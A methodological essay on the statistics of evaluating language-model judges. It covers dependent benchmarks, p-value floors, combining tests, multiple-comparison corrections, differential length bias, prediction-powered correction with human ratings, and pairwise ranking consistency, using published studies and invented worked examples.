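Researchers with few benchmarks can raise the count by treating something else, such as scoring dimensions, as benchmarks. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *StatABench*, tested language models on statistics problems and had Gemini 3 Pro grade the reports on the open-ended ones. To check that this judge could tell a strong model from a weaker one, they had Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B work on the same three tasks. Gemini scored the reports on seven dimensions, such as structure and innovativeness. They averaged each model's scores over the tasks, which left one pair of scores per dimension, and a Wilcoxon test on the seven pairs gave p = 0.016.

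Qwen3-235B scored higher on all seven dimensions, so the p-value of 0.016 is 2/2^7, the smallest that seven pairs can give. The test treats the dimensions as independent, but the same judge scored all of them on the same three reports per model, and a report with a sound analysis tends to do well on several dimensions. If the dimensions correlate at 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 4.6, and the seven carry about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. With 14 dimensions, the smallest possible p-value would fall to 0.0001 without any more reports. If Zhu and colleagues had used the three tasks as observations, it would have been 0.25.

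Gemini's scores may still distinguish these two models, since some of the gaps are large (0.83 against 0.45 for practicality, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the p-value adds little to the scores.

Overlapping subsets can inflate the count much further. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods for choosing small sets of coding tasks that would predict an agent's score on the full benchmark. They tried the methods on 1,000 artificial test sets and ran Wilcoxon tests on the 1,000 pairs of errors. Each test set held 250 tasks from the same pool of 500, so any two shared about half their tasks.

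Ayyad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the p-values too small, so they grouped the test sets into nine levels of difficulty and applied a sign test to the levels. Their method did better on all nine levels in one comparison (p = 0.004) and on eight in another (p = 0.039). Nine is a much more realistic sample size, although the levels still draw on the same 500 tasks and the same few agents.

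### Benchmarks that share raters, texts or an author

Separately named benchmarks can also be dependent. Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*, compared their automatic evaluator of generated images with two older ones, CompBench++ and GenEval, on 100 images in each of five categories (spatial relations, counts, colours, shapes and textures). The new evaluator had the highest correlation with human ratings in every category. Five independent wins over one rival would give p = 0.0625 in a two-sided sign test, but the same four people rated all 500 images, so any quirk in how they rated could affect all five results.

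How researchers process the human ratings can also affect all the results. Pramanik and colleagues rounded the average of the four ratings to a whole number. Without rounding, the new evaluator's overall correlation falls from 0.222 to 0.104, and its lead over CompBench++ falls by more than half, from 0.238 to 0.109.

If two benchmarks both contain summaries of the same news articles, a judge that happens to handle those articles well will probably beat the baseline on both.

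The choice of benchmarks is harder to correct for, because the tests treat them as a random sample of tasks. In practice authors choose them, and they may have developed the judge with those tasks in mind. MTDEval's largest gain over Qwen3-8B was on the benchmark its own team had built. Demšar simulated this kind of favouritism by making the chance of picking a data set proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−bd))

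where d is one algorithm's lead in accuracy on that data set and b is the strength of the bias. With b = 15, a data set on which the algorithm leads by 10 percentage points is about 4.5 times as likely to be picked as one on which it trails by 10. As the bias grew, the tests became more likely to report a significant difference.

Leaving out unfavourable results does even more damage. If two judges are equally good and a team tries six benchmarks, the new judge will win on at least three of them 66% of the time, and the team could report only those three. If the team had chosen three benchmarks in advance, the new judge would have won on all of them only 12.5% of the time.

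### Testing inside each benchmark and combining the results

Counting wins ignores how precisely each benchmark measures the gain. One can instead test the gain within each benchmark, with the Williams test or a bootstrap, and then combine the p-values.

Suppose each of the team's benchmarks has 100 sessions and the correlations are about as high as on the first. One-sided Williams tests then give p-values of 0.36, 0.10 and 0.014 for the gains of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.12. The tests need to be one-sided here because a two-sided p-value is also small when the new judge is clearly worse, so combining two-sided p-values would count a loss as evidence for a gain.

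Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

X = −2 × Σ ln p

If there is no true gain on any benchmark and the benchmarks are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. The team's X is 15.2 with 6 degrees of freedom, so the combined p-value is 0.019.

This is much lower than the 0.25 from the sign test, but it supports a weaker claim. Fisher's null hypothesis is that the new judge has no true gain on any of the three benchmarks, so rejecting it means only that there is a true gain on at least one. One-sided p-values of 0.0001, 0.9 and 0.9 would give a combined p-value of 0.004, even though the new judge probably did worse on two of the three.

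### Counting the benchmarks with a true gain

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for estimating how many data sets show a true gain. Papers usually count the data sets with p below 0.05, but if two algorithms were equally good on 100 independent data sets, there would still be a 99.4% chance of counting at least one.

Their method asks whether there are true gains on at least one data set, then on at least two, and so on. For the question "at least u", it sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values. Even if all of those reflect true gains, there must be evidence of one more among the rest. There are two ways to test the remaining p-values. The Bonferroni version multiplies the smallest of them by their number, and the Fisher version combines them with Fisher's method. For the invented team, the steps are:

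1. Sort the p-values: 0.014, 0.10, 0.36.
2. At least one true gain: use all three. Bonferroni gives 3 × 0.014 = 0.042 and Fisher gives 0.019, so both versions pass.
3. At least two: set aside 0.014. Bonferroni gives 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 and Fisher gives 0.16, so both fail.
4. Stop at the first failure. The estimate is the last number that passed, which is one.

The team can say with 95% confidence that its judge has a true gain on at least one of the three benchmarks. It can't claim a true gain on all three, because that would require every p-value to be below 0.05, and the largest is 0.36. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) applies the same kind of test to three studies of gene activity in mice. It describes requiring an effect in every study as the most appealing standard but also the strictest.

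The Bonferroni version is valid even if the data sets depend on each other, but the Fisher version is valid only if they are independent. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with no true differences, where two-thirds of the data sets were in groups with correlated results. The Bonferroni version overestimated the number of true gains in 4.6% of simulations, the Fisher version in 23.4% and the usual count in 94.3%.

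They then applied the method to published comparisons of language-processing systems:

| Comparison | Data sets | Independent? | Usual count | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar parsers, Mate and SpaCy | 7 | Yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Grammar parsers, Mate and Redshift | 7 | Yes | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Part-of-speech taggers | 23 | Yes | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentiment classifiers | 12 | No | 10 | 6 | 10 |
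| Word similarity | 12 | No | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The Fisher version can find more true gains than there are individually significant results. Mate was significantly better than Redshift on only two of seven kinds of text, but the largest of the seven p-values was 0.17. Seven independent p-values would be very unlikely to all be this low if most of the true gains were zero. To test the claim of at least five true gains, the method combines the three largest p-values, 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166, into a single p-value of 0.045.

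The counts for the tagger comparison describe differences in either direction, not just gains. Dror and colleagues name six languages in which the tagger MIMICK outperforms its rival, but in their table it scores lower in three of them: Tamil, Basque and Indonesian. MIMICK leads in only 13 of the 23 languages, so there can't be good evidence of a true gain in 16. The p-values must therefore have been small for clear losses too.

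The word-similarity comparison is the closest to a comparison of judges. Two programs rated how similar pairs of words are, and Dror and colleagues compared each program's Spearman correlation with human ratings on 12 data sets. One of these, WS-353, is the union of two others, so its result isn't separate evidence. One of the six data sets that the method identified was again a loss. Some of the p-values are also puzzling. A gain of 0.045 on 30 word pairs has p = 0.0001, but the Williams test would give about 0.2 even if the two programs' scores correlated at 0.95. These counts aren't reliable, although the method is sound.

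### What each method answers

None of this estimates the size of the gain on a new task. A random-effects average, the standard tool for combining medical trials, does. It assumes that the true gain varies from task to task with a standard deviation τ, and that each benchmark measures its own true gain with a standard error s. If s is the same everywhere, the variance of the average gain is

(τ² + s²)/k

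More sessions reduce s, but only more benchmarks reduce the part of the standard error that comes from τ. If true gains vary across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.05, three benchmarks leave a standard error of at least 0.05/√3 ≈ 0.029, even with a million sessions on each.

The team's gains differ by no more than sampling noise would produce with 100 sessions each, so the usual estimate of τ is zero. The average gain is then 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.13. But three benchmarks are too few to estimate τ well, so an interval that treats the estimate as exact is too narrow. The Hartung-Knapp correction is a common way to account for this. When all the standard errors are equal, it gives the same interval as the t-test over benchmarks, from −0.05 to 0.19.

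| Method | Question | Result for the invented team |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test, Wilcoxon test | Does the new judge tend to win on tasks like these? | p = 0.25 |
| t-test over benchmarks | Is its average gain on tasks like these different from zero? | p = 0.14 |
| Random-effects average | How large is that average gain? | 0.07, from −0.05 to 0.19 with the correction |
| Fisher's method | Is there a true gain on at least one of these three benchmarks? | p = 0.019 |
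| Dror and colleagues' count | On how many of these three is there a true gain? | At least one |

The only significant results are about the three benchmarks. The evidence that the judge will do better on new tasks is weak, and p-values from within the benchmarks can't make up for having only three of them. Demšar's tests treat the data sets as a sample from a larger population of problems. Dror and colleagues describe these tests as checking whether at least one data set shows a difference, but that description fits Fisher's method better.

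### Many judges, dimensions and baselines

Other papers make too many comparisons. A team that tests three versions of its judge on four rating dimensions against five baselines runs 60 tests. If there were no true differences, an average of three tests would still be significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction would require each p-value to be below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, and the team would then miss many true gains.

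Holm's correction gives the same protection and never finds fewer significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and divides 0.05 by the number of tests that remain. Suppose a team compares one judge with one baseline on four dimensions:

| Dimension | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Coherence | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
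| Helpfulness | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No |
| Fluency | 0.20 | none, because the procedure has stopped | No |

Without a correction, the team would have claimed three gains. With Bonferroni's, which uses 0.0125 throughout, it would have claimed one.

Holm's looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose m of the dimensions have no true gain. When Holm's procedure first reaches one of them, at least m tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m p-values falls below 0.05/m is at most 5%, even if the tests depend on each other. Unlike the sign test over dimensions, Holm's correction therefore also works for dimensions scored on the same sessions.

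A team can also avoid unnecessary tests. Comparing every pair among six judges takes 15 tests, while comparing one new judge with five baselines takes five. If the claim is only about the new method, Demšar advises making only the comparisons that include it.

To compare several judges on several benchmarks, he recommends starting with the Friedman test, which ranks the judges on each benchmark and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If three judges finish in the same order on all three benchmarks, the exact p-value is 1/36, or about 0.028. That is lower than 0.25, the lowest possible with two judges, but it shows only that the three judges aren't all equally good, not that the winner is better than the runner-up.

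### Tuning the judge on the test ratings

Corrections for multiple tests work only if the team counts everything it tried, including prompts, which are easy to forget. A developer might try ten versions of a judge's prompt on the same 100 rated sessions, keep the one with the highest correlation and report it as the new judge.

Suppose all ten versions are equally good and their scores correlate at 0.95 with each other. On 100 sessions, the difference between two such versions has a standard error of about 0.027, so the best of ten will beat the average version by about 0.03 through luck alone. That is more than the team's smallest gain and nearly half of its middle one. The Williams test on the winning version doesn't account for the other nine, so its p-value is too small. Running the chosen prompt again on the same sessions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the prompt scored well by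 happening to suit those sessions.

Numerical settings offer the same temptation. Pramanik and colleagues' evaluator uses a threshold to decide whether an object's colour, shape or texture matches the request. They varied it and recomputed the overall correlation with human ratings for these three properties:

| Threshold | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.204 |
| 0.6 | 0.175 |
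| 0.7 | 0.142 |

The best setting scores 0.07 higher than the worst, a difference as large as the invented team's middle gain. Pramanik and colleagues say they chose 0.5 before collecting the ratings because it is the midpoint of the scale. That is plausible, but they published no dated plan that would let readers check it.

Choosing among existing judges has the same effect. Zhu and colleagues picked Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 and Grok-4 because it agreed best with human raters. Its average Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.51, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Grok-4. They then reported its agreement with people as evidence that it was reliable, but for one of the two agent systems they tested, the seven kappas and the average of 0.51 are the same numbers they had used to choose it. The average for the other system was 0.41. Gemini's lead is too large for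 selection to explain easily, but the 0.51 is probably somewhat too high.

As with choosing a seed, the team can avoid this problem by tuning the prompt on one set of rated sessions and testing it on another. With only 100 sessions, splitting them in half would raise the standard error of the gain from 0.055 to about 0.077. Cross-validation wastes less data. The team tunes the prompt on four-fifths of the sessions, scores the remaining fifth with it, and repeats this until every session has been scored. If the team instead tuned the prompt on one of its three benchmarks, only the other two could count as evidence about new tasks, and the lowest p-value possible in the sign test would rise to 0.5.

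### The same floor inside an accuracy benchmark

The sign test's floor also limits comparisons within a benchmark when each answer is simply right or wrong. This applies to AI agents that solve tasks and to judges that pick the better of two conversations. McNemar's test compares two systems on the same n items and uses only the items on which exactly one of them is right. If there are m such items and they all favour the same system, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/2^m. At least six are needed to get below 0.05, so the smallest gap in accuracy that can be significant is

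6/n

On 100 items this is 6 percentage points. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculated the floor for seven benchmarks of AI agents. They also used simulations to estimate how large a true gap would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting it:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap that can be significant | True gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
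| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 points | 13.3 points |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 points | 12.2 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 points | 30.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 points | 24.9 points |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst of 32 runs were only 15.2 points apart, so no two runs could differ significantly. After a correction for multiple tests, the share of pairs without a significant difference ranged from 22% on USACO to 100% on SciCode and AssistantBench.

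The gap needed in practice is larger than the floor because each system usually solves some tasks that the other doesn't. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the best run, which cost $170.78, led a run that cost $34.16 by 14.6 points, or seven tasks out of 48, but the difference wasn't significant after the correction. If the better run had solved every task the other solved plus seven more, the uncorrected p-value would be 0.016. If it had solved ten tasks that the other missed and missed three that the other solved, the gap would be the same but the uncorrected p-value would be 0.09.

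Srinivasan and Menzies found that 40% of the pairs on SWE-bench Verified Mini were undecided, but only 5% of all pairs could be shown to be equivalent, meaning that the 90% interval for the difference lay within 10 points of zero.

*PersonalAI 2.0* (2026), a paper on a retrieval system for personalised AI agents, uses McNemar's test to compare a language-model judge's verdicts with human ones in 15 combinations of system and benchmark. Fourteen of the tests were not significant, and the paper concludes that the judge is a reliable substitute for people. But McNemar's test only detects whether one kind of error is more common than the other. A judge that wrongly accepted 20 answers and wrongly rejected 20 others would pass with p = 1. The one significant result isn't strong evidence against the judge, because 15 independent tests produce at least one false positive 54% of the time. The paper's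 average raw agreement of 0.95 and average Cohen's kappa of 0.88 are much better support for its conclusion.

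## What a proven gain in correlation allows a user to conclude

Suppose the hypothetical team rates enough sessions to prove that its judge correlates better with human ratings than the baseline does, at 0.52 against 0.45. People who adopt the judge will mostly use it to compare systems. They will have two chatbots answer the same questions, average the judge's scores for each and test whether the averages differ. A higher correlation doesn't make this test trustworthy, and it can even make a false result more likely.

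### How a judge can agree with people and still pick the wrong system

A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still favor one of two chatbots that people rate equally. Suppose people give chatbots A and B the same scores on four questions: 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. B writes longer answers, and the judge adds a point for length, so it matches the human scores for A but gives B 3, 5, 7 and 9. Over the eight answers, the judge's scores correlate with the human ones at 0.98, even though it puts B ahead on every question. More questions would only make B's lead more significant.

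If both chatbots wrote long answers, the extra point would raise both averages and leave the difference between them unchanged. *Differential bias*, an error that favours one system over the other, distorts the comparison.

Random errors partly hide such a bias, because they make the difference between the averages less certain. A judge with less noise and the same bias therefore produces more false positives. Suppose that two equally good chatbots each have 400 sessions, and that the judge's score is the human rating plus random noise, with a bonus for B of 0.2 standard deviations of the human ratings. An ordinary test at the 5% level would then declare a winner this often:

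| Judge's correlation with human ratings, within each chatbot | False positives |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25% |
| 0.52 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 72% |

Without the bonus, all three figures would be 5%. The gain of 0.07 could come from reducing the judge's noise or from weakening its reward for length. Switching to the team's new judge makes false findings more common if it is less noisy than the baseline but rewards length just as much, and rarer if the team improved it by weakening that reward.

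### The evalstats simulations

Ian Arawjo studied this problem in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces the evalstats software package. The simulations started with human scores that were yes or no, 1 to 5, or continuous. Arawjo then created judge scores by adding faults found in real judges, such as a shift in favour of one group, a reward for length, a compressed scale or occasional wild errors. One set of simulations changed a single fault at a time, and another varied bias, noise and sample size together. To measure false positives, Arawjo used datasets in which the groups didn't truly differ.

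Across about 2,000 such combinations, nine standard tests run on the raw judge scores gave false positives 15% to 17% of the time on average, instead of 5%. The relation to agreement depended on the kind of score:

| Scores | Measure of agreement | False positives as agreement rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, intraclass correlation | Peak at about 0.80 to 0.90, return to 5% only above 0.99 |
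| Continuous | Pearson's correlation | Keep rising |
| Yes or no | Cohen's kappa | Fall, but can still be about 37% at 0.81 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. As in the table of invented judges, the rise occurs because less noise exposes the bias. Rounding probably explains the fall at the top of the 1-to-5 scale. If a judge has almost no noise and a bias of less than half a point, rounding to whole numbers removes the bias.

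When Arawjo simulated judges with noise but no bias, false positives stayed at 5% at every level of agreement, so high agreement alone doesn't raise the false positive rate. Nor does the peak show that better judges usually mislead more, because the simulations vary noise while holding bias fixed, and real judges that agree better with people may well have less bias too. But a judge with a kappa of 0.85 can still have enough bias to create a false finding.

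Arawjo also ran the tests on real judges' scores, where the false-positive rates averaged 57% to 97%, depending on the test. This was a deliberately extreme case, because a different judge scored each group. A team that uses one judge throughout should expect lower rates.

### A false finding from a validated judge

A demonstration closer to normal practice uses 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters gave the essays on each topic almost the same average score, from 3.06 to 3.15 on a 5-point scale, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.47). Six language models also scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores.

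Arawjo imagines a researcher who has only the models' scores and human ratings for 30 random essays per topic. On these 120 essays, the weighted kappa between the models and the raters is 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale. Reassured, the researcher tests whether the models' scores on all 860 essays differ between topics. They do (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly even after Holm's correction. These differences all come from errors by the models, which scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low.

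The researcher blinded the raters, sampled at random and used several models, so the failure wasn't due to carelessness. Arawjo picked these topics because their human averages were nearly equal, so the case proves that validation can fail in this way but doesn't show how often it does.

A bias can also hide a real improvement. In a second demonstration, with synthetic data, a new prompt makes a chatbot's feedback shorter and raises its quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge scores longer feedback higher, which almost exactly cancels the gain. The difference in raw scores is −0.08, even though the judge's intraclass correlation with human ratings is 0.83.

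### Correcting the judge with a few human ratings

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes an alternative to building better judges: accept that the judge is biased, measure the bias and subtract it. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a small set of human ratings. For two chatbots that answer the same 1,000 questions, it could go like this:

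1. The judge scores all 2,000 answers.
2. The team draws 100 questions at random, and people rate both answers to each.
3. On these 100 questions, the judge puts B ahead by 0.32 points and people put it ahead by 0.05. The judge's error is 0.27.
4. On the other 900 questions, the judge puts B ahead by 0.30. Subtracting the error leaves 0.03.

This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for yes-or-no verdicts.

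Subtraction alone, though, can produce a less precise estimate than the human ratings would on their own, a risk that *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* also points out. For example, if the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of one point from question to question, for both people and the judge, and the two sets of differences correlate at 0.52, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.103, while the 100 human ratings alone would give 0.100.

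The remedy is a weight λ on the judge's scores:

estimate = H + λ(J₉₀₀ − J₁₀₀)

H is the human difference on the 100 rated questions, and J₁₀₀ and J₉₀₀ are the judge's differences on the rated and unrated ones. With λ = 1 this is the plain subtraction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the best value as

λ = covariance of the human and judge differences / ((1 + L/U) × variance of the judge differences)

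where L and U are the numbers of rated and unrated questions. Here λ is 0.52/(1 + 100/900) = 0.47. The estimate becomes 0.04 with a standard error of 0.087, and its 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.21. The raw judge scores would have given an interval from 0.24 to 0.36.

In Arawjo's simulations, this kind of correction brought the average false-positive rate of all nine tests to between 4.4% and 5.3%. On the essays, it raised the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random draws of essays for human rating, the corrected test showed a difference between topics in 5% of the draws.

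Gao and colleagues tested the method on six collections of machine translations with complete human ratings. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs with human ratings and 800 with the ratings hidden, then checked whether the resulting interval contained the difference found in the full data. Intervals from the raw scores of GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained it only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

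### What the gain is worth in human ratings

With the correction in place, a better judge makes the result more precise. Arawjo expresses this as an effective number of human ratings:

effective ratings = L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

L is the number of rated items per system, N is the total number of items and ρ is the judge's correlation with the human ratings. For 100 rated items out of 1,000, the formula gives:

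| ρ | ρ² | Effective ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 122 |
| 0.52 | 0.27 | 132 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 156 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 236 |
| 0.87 | 0.76 | 314 |

The team's gain is therefore worth about 10 extra ratings for every 100 human ratings, so the new judge with 92 ratings does as well as the baseline with 100. Even with unlimited judge scores, 100 human ratings would be worth only 125 with the baseline and 137 with the new judge. The same gain of 0.07 is worth far more when the correlation is already high. Going from 0.80 to 0.87 adds 78 effective ratings per 100.

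Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the simulated judges increased the effective number of ratings by a factor of about 1.5. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The invented baseline is almost exactly at this lower limit, and the new judge is well below 0.4. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and a team whose raters are very expensive might accept a weaker judge. Unreliable raters also lower ρ, so a low value doesn't always mean the judge is poor.

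When two systems answer the same questions, the ρ in the formula is the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human score differences, which is usually lower than the correlation between single scores. On Czech-to-Ukrainian translations, Gao and colleagues found average correlations of 0.25 for differences and 0.43 for single scores across many metrics and pairs of systems. With plenty of unrated items, the share of human ratings saved is about ρ², so a correlation of 0.25 would save 6% and one of 0.43 would save 18%. A published session-level correlation may therefore overstate how many human ratings a judge will save in a paired comparison.

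Giving the two systems different inputs does not solve this problem, as it increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Gao and colleagues suggest choosing metrics by the average ρ² for differences, which they call the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. Because the ratio squares the correlation, a judge that ranks answers in reverse order can still score well.

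### When the correction fails

The items for human rating have to be a random sample. If people rate only suspicious conversations, they measure the judge's error on those and learn little about the rest. When Arawjo simulated strongly non-random selection, the Friedman test's false-positive rate reached 59% in the worst case, despite the correction. Paired t-tests were more robust, with an average false-positive rate of 5.4% across mild and strong violations of random selection.

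The ratings must also be new. If the team has used them to improve the judge's prompt, the judge will make unusually few errors on them, and the correction will be too small.

The correction is also less reliable with few human ratings. evalstats reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human ratings per system, and Arawjo advises at least 30. The weight λ is hard to estimate from so few ratings, so the package pulls it towards a more stable value and widens the interval to reflect the uncertainty. Gao and colleagues found that a corrected test based on the normal distribution could give too many false positives in small samples, and they propose a permutation test instead.

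Perfect agreement on 30 items is also a problem, because the correction then assumes the judge makes no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items per system, one that the judge scores too high and one that it scores too low, each by the smallest possible amount.

### Bootstrap intervals below 100 items

Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals for average scores on fewer than 100 items. On yes-or-no data, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true average 69% of the time with 15 items and 88% with 50. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, stayed near 95%. On 1-to-5 scores, the bootstrap intervals contained the true average 92% of the time with 15 items and nearly 95% with 100.

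The yes-or-no results are poor partly because small samples often contain only one answer. If a system passes 98% of all tests, it will pass all 15 tests in a random sample about 74% of the time. Every resample then gives 100%, so the interval has no width.

This advice doesn't settle whether the invented team can bootstrap its gain in correlation. Arawjo's simulations covered averages and differences between averages, and the recommended replacements work only for those. Ratings of 100 sessions will rarely all be identical, so that failure is unlikely. But correlations bring other problems, such as skewed sampling distributions and sensitivity to extreme scores. Finding out how well the bootstrap interval works for the gain would require simulating the gain itself, with realistic ties and sample sizes.

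### Errors that hardly change a ranking

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that common checks make judges look worse than they are. They study judges that compare two texts at a time. To turn such verdicts into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and sets

probability that text i beats text j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

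Percentage agreement counts a verdict for the weaker text the same whether the two texts' strengths differ by 0.1 or by 3. With a gap of 0.1, the stronger text wins 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is hardly a mistake. With a gap of 3, the stronger text wins 95% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence of an error.

Two judges with the same pairwise agreement can therefore produce rankings of different quality. Ten texts, for example, make 45 pairs. A judge that swaps first with second, third with fourth and so on gets five pairs wrong, and its ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the correct ranking. A judge that moves the worst text up five places also gets five pairs wrong, but its correlation is 0.82.

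Brocai and Becker simulated judges that agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time and differed only in which verdicts they disagreed with. As the disagreements moved from close pairs to distant ones, the correlation with the true ranking fell sharply. The effect was smaller for judges that agreed with the human verdicts more often.

They then had six small language models compare 200 school texts from a corpus called CLEAR, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which people had graded from 1 to 6. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker measured how often a model kept its verdict when the order changed, and correlated this consistency with how well the model's ranking matched the human one:

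| Consistency on | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.56 |
| The closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 |
| The most distant quarter | 0.90 |

The most striking case is Gemma-3-4B, which kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs on CLEAR, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally with the human one, at 0.68 and 0.69 respectively.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the 12 data points come from only six models. The weak result for all pairs also depends heavily on one model, Gemma-3-12B. Overall consistency correlates with ranking accuracy at 0.83 on the essays and 0.37 on CLEAR, but the CLEAR figure rises to 0.90 without that model. The experiments on real texts measure whether models agree with themselves, so only the simulation supports the claim about agreement with people.

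### Where the two arguments conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between Arawjo and Brocai and Becker comes from different uses of a judge. Someone who ranks 200 essays, from poor to excellent, needs the judge to correctly order essays that differ greatly in quality, and mistakes between essays of similar quality matter little. But if the goal is to test whether one chatbot is better than another, the judge's errors need to be equal for both, however well it ranks individual texts.

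According to Brocai and Becker, a judge that is right about distant pairs but breaks near-ties by length is much better than one with the opposite pattern. That is reasonable for essays, but a judge that settles close pairs by an irrelevant feature can mislead a user who is comparing chatbots. Suppose that two equally good chatbots, A and B, answer 1,000 questions, and that their answers are nearly equal in quality on 600 of them. If B always writes the longer answer, the judge picks B in all 600. If the other 400 split evenly, B wins 800 of the 1,000 comparisons, although people would prefer it in about 500.

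Errors on close pairs average out only if they have no consistent direction. Gemma-3-4B's errors mostly have none, because the model favours whichever text comes first, and showing each pair in both orders turns this preference into a tie. Showing both orders does not remove a preference for longer texts.

Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more when people rank leading models of almost equal quality. A small bias is also most likely to exceed the true difference in these comparisons, so a user would need human ratings of both models' answers even if the judge had ranked the essays almost perfectly.
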